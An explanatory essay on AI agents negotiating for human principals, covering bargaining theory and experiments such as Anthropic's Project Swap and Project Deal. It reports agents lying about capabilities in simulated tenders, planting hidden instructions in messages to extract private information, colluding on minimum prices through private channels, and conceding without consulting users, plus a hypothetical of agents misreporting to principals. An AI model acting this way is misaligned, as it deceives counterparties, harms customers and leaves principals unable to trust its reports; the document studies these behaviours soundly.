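- *Withholding* means leaving out something true that the other side would like to know. The tenant's agent doesn't mention that she must leave her current flat in three weeks.
- *Bluffing* means overstating how firm one's own position is. The agent says she will walk away unless she gets six months, though she would take nine.
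- *Lying* means stating a false fact so that the other side believes it. The agent says she has an offer on another flat, and she has none.
- *Manipulating* means getting a decision in a way that bypasses the other side's judgement. The agent hides an instruction in its message, and the landlord's agent obeys it.

A bluff is literally false, as a lie is, but it differs because it concerns the speaker's own limits and intentions, where experienced negotiators expect some exaggeration and discount it. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers make roughly the same distinction. They forbid false statements of material fact to third parties, but under a comment on the rule, a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such facts.

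That distinction depends on a shared convention, which language models may not follow. If the landlord's agent takes "six months or nothing" literally, it may end the talks or report that the tenant refuses to compromise. The tenant may not know that her agent bluffed. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested often turned a user's flexible preference into a fixed demand without asking.

Agents lie about facts as well. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a simulated business tender in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that at least one false claim appeared in 84% to 88% of sessions, and that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents could learn from earlier rounds. American models did no better.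 However, *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four language models with human negotiators in bargaining experiments, reports only occasional deceptive tactics.

### What a loyal representative may do

Loyalty determines what an agent owes its principal but not how it may treat everyone else, so a perfectly loyal agent might lie to others whenever lying helps its principal.

The argument for ordinary secrecy is that the other side can use what it learns. When Liu made agents reveal their principals' reservation values, the principals got clearly worse deals. A rule that required only one side to answer every question would move money to the other side.

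An agent can reveal a secret even by refusing to answer. Suppose the landlord's agent asks whether the tenant has another flat in view. If the tenant's agent says yes when she has one and "I can't discuss that" when she doesn't, the refusal reveals that she has no alternative. To keep the secret, her agent must refuse in both cases, which means it can't mention a real alternative when that would help her.

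The argument for a duty of truthfulness is that false statements prevent trades. If the tenant's agent can't believe what the landlord's agent says about the repairs, it can't safely offer a later date in return for a shorter lease. A person who lies in negotiations mostly damages their own reputation, but a popular model that lies can do more harm because it may represent thousands of tenants. Once landlords learn that it invents rival offers, they will also doubt the tenants who really have one.

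One objection is that this duty disadvantages the tenant and mostly benefits other people. That is fair, and it means the tenant has little incentive to accept the duty, so a developer or the law would have to impose it. The disadvantage can be real. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than the model before it but worse at negotiating good deals.

Much of that disadvantage disappears if the duty forbids only false statements and lets the agent stay silent. The tenant's agent could then decline to discuss her deadline but couldn't deny that she has one. It could also reject an offer of nine months and ask for six, which is firm but not false. Bluffing is the hardest case. A ban on bluffs protects nobody if both sides expect them, but an agent that can't tell whether the other side expects them has good reason not to bluff. Manipulation can't be defended in the same way, because it works only if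 the other agent fails to judge the proposal for itself.

Developers have not settled these rules. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing a Financial Times report, says Anthropic is consulting law firms on how lawyers represent a client while still respecting fair outcomes. Clubic, citing the same report, says the company also wants to know how wary an agent should be of the other side's AI without becoming paranoid.

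### How much costless messages can carry

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

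Suppose the tenant's urgency is a number *m* between 0 (no hurry) and 1 (desperate), and the landlord considers every value equally likely. He chooses how much to hurry his builders, a number *y* on the same scale. He wants *y* to equal *m*, because he doesn't want to pay for overtime she doesn't need or lose a tenant who can't wait. She wants slightly more hurry, *y* = *m* + 0.1, and this difference of 0.1 is the sender's *bias*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between *y* and the level they want.

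Exact figures can't remain credible here. If the landlord believed them, the agent of a tenant whose true figure is 0.5 would report 0.6. The landlord would learn to subtract 0.1, the agent would start adding 0.2, and soon the figures would be meaningless.

Two rough messages can survive. Let the agent say "no rush" when *m* is below some boundary *a*, and "urgent" when it is above. The landlord's best response to each message is the midpoint of its interval, so he chooses *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. A tenant exactly at the boundary must find the two equally good, or her agent would do better by moving the boundary. Her preferred level, *a* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

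*a* + 0.1 = ½[*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + ¼

This gives *a* = 0.3. The landlord answers "no rush" with 0.15 and "urgent" with 0.65. A tenant at 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so her agent has no reason to say "urgent". A tenant at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so her agent says "urgent".

The scale has no room for a third message. The same boundary condition makes each interval longer than the one before by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would therefore have a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale has length 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two intervals don't fit, so the agent can't convey anything.

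So a small difference in what the two sides want reduces a continuous scale to two words, one of which covers 70% of cases. The agents may not communicate even that much, because there is always another equilibrium in which the landlord ignores every message. Crawford and Sobel also show that, if the two sides coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar, so agents with similar aims can tell each other more.

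The tenant in this example also has a selfish reason to want an honest agent. With two messages, her average loss is 0.041 and the landlord's is 0.031. If her agent could only tell the truth, and the landlord knew it, her loss would fall to 0.01 and his to zero. Exaggerating is worse for her because he already allows for it. But she has this reason only before she knows her own urgency, and only if he can tell that her agent is honest. Once the talks begin, she would gain most from a false figure that he believes.

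An agent's claim about which terms matter more to its principal is often easier to believe than a claim about how much each term matters. A tenant's agent can call every term urgent, but if it says the date matters more than the length of the lease, it also has to say the length matters less. If that ranking is false, the tenant may get the date and lose the length, which she wanted more. Agents can still gain from a false ranking, for example by claiming to care about whatever the other side wants most and then conceding it in exchange for something else.

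### Why loyal agents lose good deals

Even agents that never misread each other will miss some deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a sale under these conditions:

- one seller and one buyer are negotiating over one item;
- each knows what the item is worth to them, and knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value, which is independent of their own;
- the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale is worthwhile;
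- either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose;
- no outsider adds money.

They proved that, when each side acts in its own interest, no procedure can complete every sale in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

One way to make honesty safe is to let each side's price depend only on what the other side reports. For the bicycle that is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to the seller, the buyer then pays 80 and the seller receives 100. Neither can improve their own price by exaggerating, and every worthwhile sale goes through. But the seller receives 20 more than the buyer pays, and somebody else has to supply the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that completes all worthwhile sales needs outside money on average.

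For any protocol, a designer could build a simpler procedure in which the agents report their private values and the procedure carries out whatever they would have done under the original protocol. So if no procedure of this simple kind works, a longer conversation or a cleverer protocol won't work either.

The loss can be large. If each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the bicycle at least 25 more than the seller does, so the bicycle with a gain of 20 stays unsold. This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but loses only about 16% of the total gains, because the missed sales are the ones with the smallest gains.

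This loss comes from each agent's loyalty to its principal. Each holds out for a better price because its principal gains from that on average, and sometimes both hold out too long. More capable agents can't avoid the loss, because the theorem already assumes that both sides play perfectly. The loss disappears if, for example, everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 90 and the seller's is below 90, because a fixed price of 90 then always works. It shrinks when there are many buyers and sellers, because each has less influence on the price.

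### Proof, inspection and privacy

Software agents might be able to prove what they say, which would change the conditions for believing them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981. In those models, an agent can withhold information but can't lie about it.

People tend to disclose verifiable facts even when they don't have to. Suppose tenants can prove how often they have paid rent on time. Those with perfect records show them, so a landlord who sees no record assumes at least one late payment. Tenants with one late payment then do better by showing their records, and so on until only the worst payers stay silent and the landlord knows nearly everything. But a tenant who keeps her records private for some other reason now looks like a bad payer too, so tenants are under pressure to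 give up privacy even though disclosure is voluntary.

This works for facts that leave a trace, such as a payment record, a builder's invoice or the end date of a lease. But the theorem concerns values, and nothing proves that a bicycle is worth 100 to somebody. A signed instruction proves only what the principal wrote. A buyer who would pay 100 can sign a limit of 85, and a seller who would take 80 can sign a minimum of 95, each hoping that the other will give way because the agent can't go past the signed figure. Both documents are genuine, but together they prevent a sale that both principals would have accepted.

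The agents could go further and inspect each other's full instructions, as each side in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* could read the other's program. Instructions in English reveal less than a program does about what an agent will do, because the same words can produce different behaviour and the principal can change them in a private message during the negotiation. The other side needs proof that the instructions it reads are the ones the agent is following. Full inspection would also expose the tenant's reservation value, her reasons for moving and whatever else she told her agent.

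A truthful agent can still pass on false information from its principal. If the landlord knows that his agent never lies, he can falsely tell it that he needs two months' deposit, and it will repeat this in good faith. The incentive to exaggerate has moved from the agent to the principal, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result now applies to him.

Being software therefore doesn't exempt AI agents from the theorem. But they can show each other part of their briefs rather than the whole. An agent could prove that it runs under a rule against false statements of fact while keeping its principal's limits private. The landlord would then have some reason to believe a claim about a rival offer, though he would still have to guess how long a lease the tenant would accept. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has considered digitally signed documents that verify a user's instructions and objectives,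 along with the rules the agent must follow. Sharing the objectives would reveal more of the user's private information than sharing the rules.

### Language models compared with the equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how language models bargain when one side has private information. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The agents take turns making formal offers for up to ten rounds and can include any message with each offer. Each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth.

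The benchmark is an equilibrium in which each side chooses its best strategy and draws sensible conclusions from the other's moves. When the seller makes the first offer, a buyer with high demand accepts it, and a buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the second round. A buyer with high demand could easily claim that demand is low but loses more from delay, so the seller can infer low demand from a buyer's willingness to wait but not from a message.

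In the core experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with itself, in 2,160 negotiations overall. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them. Before counting delay, they captured 95.4% of the *first-best surplus*, the most the two firms could earn together if nobody had private information. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After counting delay, they kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

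| Models | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The best models found better contracts but took longer to find them. The baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such offers. The flagship models never accepted one. Waiting seems to have conveyed little about a buyer's demand. In equilibrium, buyers with low demand take about half a round longer than buyers with high demand, but with language models the difference was only 0.2 rounds.

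The figures discounted for delay are hard to apply to a real deal, because a round between agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test. The high rate of agreement also doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Both sides knew that a profitable contract existed whatever the demand, so the ranges didn't overlap in the way the theorem requires.

The messages sent alongside the offers did affect how the buyer and seller split the surplus. When Liang and Xu removed the messages and left only the numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, while the split shifted towards the seller with Google's stronger models. The split also varied by the company that made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

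The patience stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment could explain. A principal can therefore gain by telling the agent to act as if delay mattered less than it does, much as the landlord could overstate the deposit he needs. But both agents learned both patience figures from their prompts and had no reason to doubt them, so the result shows how much a claim of patience matters when it is believed, but not whether a real counterparty would believe it.

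### Warm and dominant agents

People have also tried many ways of talking to the other side's agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The final round had 197 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including the preliminary rounds.

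GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth*, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and for *dominance*, meaning firm advocacy for one's own needs. An agent can be high on both. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with its scores.

Warm agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied. They did so by reaching more deals. In the rental and employment exercises, they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. Warm agents also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and both were associated with a higher rate of agreement.

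An agent can be warm and find trades that suit both sides while withholding a lot of information. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and employment exercises analysed both sides' priorities before each negotiation. It was instructed to hide this analysis, but it still ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction score. Some agents also did well by planting instructions in their messages that got the other side to reveal private information.

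An agent could also be warm without goodwill. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0". Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned by listening to get as much value as possible. Other agents responded well to its friendly tone, even though it gave up nothing by being friendly and the tone was not reliable evidence of what its principal wanted.

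These results are correlational, because the participants chose how warm to make their agents. Those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones. Every agent ran on the same small model, so that model's tendency to respond well to politeness may explain part of the effect. The agents also generated the satisfaction scores, although these correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58).

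The value of warmth also depends on what happens without a deal. In the rental and employment exercises, an agent that reached no agreement received 500 points out of a possible 3,500, so almost any deal was better than none. A tenant with another good flat available would gain less from an agent that closes more deals on slightly worse terms. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

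## When loyalty to the principal conflicts with cooperation

Loyalty and cooperation often require the same thing, as when the tenant's agent and the landlord's agent look for the late, short lease. In delegation games, fully loyal, capable and cooperative agents always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for their principals.

But many outcomes usually meet that standard, and they favour different people. An agent may accept an outcome that suits the group better than it suits its own principal. A principal who wants the outcome that favours him most may send an agent that bargains harder than he would. And agents can serve all their principals at the expense of people who have no agent in the conversation.

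### Giving way for the good of the group

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it pitched, haggled and made deals with the other employees' agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

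There were 201 participants, according to Clubic. Half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure that everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on a measure based on the ranking Claude had drawn up for each participant.

Whether a cooperative agent is disloyal depends on how much its principal cares about the others. Suppose Ines's agent can choose between two swaps. One gets her a book worth 10 to her and leaves Tom with nothing he wants. The other gets her a book worth 8 and gets Tom a book worth 7 to him. Under the second swap, Ines gets 2 less and Tom gets 7 more, so a loyal agent should choose it if she values Tom's enjoyment more than 2/7 (about 29%) as much as her own. She may well care that much at an office book swap, but probably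 wouldn't if Tom were a stranger competing with her for a flat.

An agent needs to know how generous its principal is as well as what she likes to read. Giving every agent the same instruction, whether to look after the group or to be ruthless, wrongs some participants, because some only want a good book and others would be embarrassed to win ruthlessly. Anthropic gave the agents these instructions, so the experiment shows their effects but not which ones the participants would have chosen.

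Agents sometimes give way without being told to. When Anthropic had three agents convert one program into different languages, the agents settled a fight with a speed contest, and the losers conceded. Ending the fight probably helped all three users. But no user had agreed to the contest or to speed as the measure, and the losing agents could have stopped fighting and asked their users before conceding.

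### What the re-runs showed

Anthropic reran every Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. According to Clubic, an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than one running on Haiku, a smaller model. That is six times the gap between ruthless and cooperative agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that instructions about negotiating style had also barely mattered in Anthropic's *Project Deal*.

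So participants in this market had little reason to fear that a considerate agent would miss out on a good book for them. But the 0.02 points are the difference between one kind of agent and another, and don't measure what would happen if everyone sent a ruthless one. Some chains of swaps only work if somebody in the middle accepts a second choice, and those swaps might not happen if every agent were ruthless.

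Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. To measure this, it had asked the participants to rank ten books themselves. An agent's ranking matched its participant's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat.

A rough calculation shows why good trading couldn't make up for this. Suppose an agent makes 100 swaps, each time for a book it ranks higher than the one it gives up. If each of these judgements is right 61% of the time, the person prefers the new book in 61 swaps and the old one in 39, a net gain of 22. With perfect knowledge, the net gain would be 100. A better negotiator can make more swaps, but its principal keeps only about a fifth of the apparent benefit. (Agents are probably right more often about books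 that are far apart in the ranking, so the real share should be higher.)

The same uncertainty applies when a cooperative agent accepts the book it ranks lower, because its principal may prefer that book. The differences of 0.02 and 0.12 points therefore measure how well agents satisfied Claude's estimate of people's preferences, which is only loosely related to their actual preferences.

Anthropic tested only its own models, on its own staff, and it benefits from the finding that a stronger model matters more than careful instructions because it sells stronger models. The staff probably also know better than most people how to instruct Claude. Colleagues who swap used books have more goodwill and less at stake than a tenant and a landlord.

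The re-runs are the best part of the design because the people and the books stayed the same while the model or the instructions changed, so a consistent difference between runs most likely comes from that change. Running the same floor dozens of times averages out luck in the trading, but it doesn't add new people. The finding about missing information seems the most likely to hold elsewhere, because there is no obvious reason an agent would learn more in five minutes from a stranger than from an Anthropic employee. A longer interview might reduce the problem a lot.

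### Sending a tougher agent

A principal can also gain from an agent whose goals differ from his own. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot give way has an advantage over one who can. A principal can get this advantage by handing the negotiation to an agent who has orders he can't change, or his own reasons to refuse. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in future claims.

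Suppose that two principals, A and B, have to divide 100. Each sends an agent with a stated minimum. The agents give each side its minimum and split what remains equally. If A's minimum is *a* and B's is *b*, A receives

*a* + ½(100 − *a* − *b*) = 50 + ½(*a* − *b*)

So each point A adds to its minimum moves half a point from B to A. But if the two minimums add up to more than 100, there is no deal and both get nothing. The table lists A's share first.

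| | B's minimum is 0 | B's minimum is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's minimum is 0** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A's minimum is 60** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Both principals would accept any amount above zero. An agent with a minimum of 60 would reject an offer of 50 that its principal would take, so it is less aligned with him than an agent with a minimum of 0. Yet against a counterparty with a minimum of 0, it gets him 80 instead of 50. A wants his agent to hold out as long as that makes B give way, but to relent if B holds out too. If the agent could relent, however, its holding out would no longer pressure B to give way.

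If both principals reason like this, both send an agent with a minimum of 60 and get nothing. Suppose instead that both choose at the same time, and each can set a minimum of either 0 or 60. If B chooses 60 with probability *p*, A expects 50 − 30*p* from a minimum of 0 and 80 − 80*p* from a minimum of 60. These are equal when *p* = 0.6, so in the equilibrium where both principals behave alike, each chooses 60 with a probability of 60%. They fail to agree 36% of the time, and each receives 32 on average instead of the 50 they would each get if both chose 0.

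A does better if he can commit first to a minimum of 60 and B can see that he has. If B must then choose a minimum of 0 or 60, he chooses 0, because 20 is better than nothing. (If B could state any minimum, he would state 40 and the division would be 60 to 40.) If B can't see A's instructions, he acts on what he expects them to be and may also choose 60. It doesn't help for A's agent to announce that it has strict orders, since an agent without them could say the same. B must also believe that the orders will last. If he thinks A will back down and privately send the agent new orders, he will hold out.

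John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to companies, where owners choose what their managers aim for. Suppose two firms make the same product, and each unit sold earns a profit of 60 minus the total number of units both firms make. Each owner can tell their manager either to maximise profit or to act as if every unit sold also brought in a bonus.

| Managers' aims, known to both sides | Units made | Profits |
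|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| One adds a bonus of 15 per unit | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| Both add a bonus of 12 per unit | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

The bonus makes a manager produce more than is good for profit. The firm gains because the rival's manager expects this and produces less. If the bonus is secret, the rival still makes 20 units, the manager with the bonus makes 27.5, and that manager's firm earns about 344 instead of 400. When both owners can use visible bonuses, neither gains by moving away from a bonus of 12, and each earns 288. Their customers benefit because the firms together make 48 units instead of 40.

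Fershtman and Judd found the reverse for firms that sell somewhat different products and compete on price. An owner then prefers a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, because a rival who knows this will also keep its prices higher, which hurts customers.

Sourbut and colleagues mention strategic delegation in their theory of delegation games but don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. Their bound on the principals' losses gets tighter as agents become more loyal, but a principal who can choose his agent may have a reason to choose a less loyal one.

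The briefs given to today's AI agents are normally private, so a tough brief should achieve little by itself. The small advantage of ruthless agents in Project Swap fits this, but the evidence is weak because an agent can also show its toughness through its messages. The Decoder reports that aggressive sellers in Project Deal got higher prices, but only because they opened with higher ones, which buyers could see. The patience figures that had such a large effect in Liang and Xu's experiment were also visible to both agents.

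The other side may be able to observe an agent's model more easily than its brief. An Agent Card, for example, names the agent's provider. If one company's agents became known for never conceding, a principal could choose that company and use the card as a threat. Other principals would then want the same agent, and more talks would end like the case of 60 against 60. A signed mandate that shows the other side a limit could have the same effect, even if it is only meant to prove what the agent may accept. A mediator that chooses the agents for both sides might prevent this.

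### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete with or check each other, at the expense of someone who relies on them to do so. It is explicit if the parties agree to it, for instance by promising each other not to sell below a certain price. It is tacit if, without any agreement, each keeps its prices high because it expects the others to cut theirs in response to a price cut.

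Cooperation between agents can harm their own principals. Suppose a letting platform supplies both the tenant's agent and the landlord's, and rewards each for every signed lease. The two agents quickly agree on a lease, and each tells its principal that nothing better is available, though both the tenant and the landlord would have done better to keep looking. This isn't agent-to-agent alignment as defined here, because the outcome is bad for the principals, but the transcript would look much like one between aligned agents, with two polite agents that understand each other and reach a deal. Better cooperation helps agents achieve their goals, which benefits the principals only if they share those goals.

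Agents that are loyal to sellers can also collude against customers. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers go to the cheapest. Each experiment had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. In theory, competition in a single round should push prices down to about the wholesale price, because any seller who charged more would lose all its customers to a rival who charged a penny less.

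When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all paid a wholesale price of 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

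A small example shows why such an arrangement can last without a contract. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each unit and charge 14. In each round there are 60 possible customers, of whom 30 would pay up to 15 and 30 up to 12. At 14, only the first 30 buy, and each seller earns 40. A seller who charges 13.99 takes all 30 and earns nearly 120, but if the others respond by dropping to 10 for good, it never earns anything again. Undercutting is therefore worth about three rounds of restraint. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, a seller can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total, so restraint pays when

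1/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ ⅔

With *n* sellers the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is ⅞ for eight sellers. More competitors make collusion harder, but agents that check prices every few seconds make it easier, because a seller who undercuts the others gains very little before they react. The public board also makes collusion easier because it reveals who has cut the price, though customers need the same board to compare offers.

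Anthropic's evidence is strong for the runs with a private channel, where the agents stated what they were doing. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers who compete fully also end up charging the same price. The more important measure is how far the price stays above 10, but Anthropic reports only that the agents' prices matched.

All the agents also ran on Claude models, and their similarity had the opposite effect in another of the study's games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication. The agents all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and ruined their own rewards. Agents that think alike apparently find it easy to make the same choice, whether that is keeping prices up or betraying each other. Sellers' agents from different developers might do both less often.

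Other experiments make it unlikely that the result is specific to Claude. Economists instructed language models to set prices that would earn as much as possible over the long run, and gave them no way to talk to each other. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. Earlier pricing algorithms needed long and costly training before they colluded, and competitors could easily exploit a firm that used them, whereas a language model can start setting prices with a few lines of instructions.

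Even profitable collusion is legally risky for the sellers. American law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as a crime, so a shopkeeper whose agent agrees on a minimum price in a private channel may be held responsible for a deal she never heard of. She might have refused the deal if asked, but an instruction to maximise profit doesn't account for that. Copying a rival's published price is generally legal, so the owner of an agent that only matches published prices doesn't have the same reason to stop it.

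Whether the sellers' agents cooperated well depends on whose welfare one counts. In the example with three sellers, the results per round are:

| Price | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| 14 | 120 | 30 | 150 |

When the agents collude, a measure that covers only the principals rises from 0 to 120, so by that measure the agents' alignment with each other is excellent. If the measure includes the customers, the total falls by 60, because 30 people who would have paid more than the product costs to supply no longer buy it. By contrast, the two owners who gave their managers bonuses did worse than they could have, but their customers got more of the product.

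Agents need not always weigh everybody's interests equally. A seller is entitled to an agent that tries to earn a profit, and competition works because each side pursues its own interest within rules that protect the others. A loyal agent can respect a rule against fixing prices, much as a loyal lawyer can refuse to lie to a court. But tacit collusion may not break any rule, since each agent sets its own price and none makes a promise.

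Customers could send their own agents. If each customer's agent bargained with the sellers in private, a seller could offer a discount that never appeared on the board, and its rivals would not know whom to punish. Minimum prices would then be harder to maintain, for the same reason that a secret brief gives a principal no advantage in strategic delegation. But in July, according to Clubic, the French competition authority reported that several firms it had questioned were concerned that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. The authority also called for open standards, so that no dominant company could set the rules for shopping by agent. Open standards would help a customer's agent reach every seller, but they would also give competing sellers' agents a common language.

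Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with the authority to correct it. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, but nobody to be able to settle disputes between platforms. In the example, a customer who pays 14 could complain to any of the three sellers, and each could truthfully reply that its agent had only matched the price on the board.

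## Unequal agents and losses that principals do not notice

Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,100 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept $900. The tenant's agent knows what she wants, keeps her limit secret and serves nobody else, but it agrees to $1,060 because the landlord's agent is better at bargaining. The tenant's agent is loyal, so in a delegation game its weaker bargaining would count as lower individual capability, not lower alignment.

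The tenant sees only the $1,060 rent. A disloyal agent that a letting platform rewards for quick deals could have signed at the same rent, and so could an excellent agent if the landlord's true minimum had been $1,050. She needs to know which kind of agent she had, because a stronger model would help her only if her agent lacked skill. If the platform is steering the agent, a stronger model may just be better at steering her. She might be able to tell the causes apart by comparing many leases. Losses from weakness should shrink when the other side's agent is weak too, whereas losses from disloyalty should benefit whoever is paying the agent.

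A loyal agent can also waste an advantage its principal has. *LLM Rationalis?* varied the quality of each side's alternatives and the time pressure on each side. With three of the four language models, the median sale price was the same whether the seller's position was strong or weak. With the fourth, in one version of the test, the seller got less from a strong position ($226,300) than from a weak one ($235,000).

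### Project Deal

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100, for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then listed more than 500 items on the company's Slack and haggled in ordinary English without consulting anyone.

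Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four.

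The comparison between the models comes from the two mixed markets, because nobody in the real market had a weaker agent. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability |
|---|---|---|
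| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Opus agents made more deals at better prices, but their advantages in the chance of selling an item and in satisfaction were not statistically significant. Two extra deals is a lot when participants averaged 5.4 each in the real market, and a few dollars matter when the median price is $12. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, which was significant. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

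Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is less informative than the estimates for the same item, because the two groups of buyers didn't buy the same items. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

### What the participants noticed

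Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus result and eleven preferred their Haiku one, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345). Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

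The survey supports this only weakly. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to agree for the result to be significant. If 61% of all such people prefer what Opus gets them, as in this sample, a survey of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. The fairness ratings are hard to interpret because an average near the middle of the scale can come from deals that were all fair or from unfair deals in both directions. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantage in buying would also have cancelled out its advantage in selling.

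Still, it would be surprising if people had noticed much, since someone with Haiku instead of Opus lost about $15 through worse prices, based on the average number of sales and purchases per person. The participants also saw four results side by side, while a real tenant sees one lease. To notice a loss, she would have to know what a better agent would have got her, and she can't learn that from her agent's report.

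### Aggressive instructions

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant.

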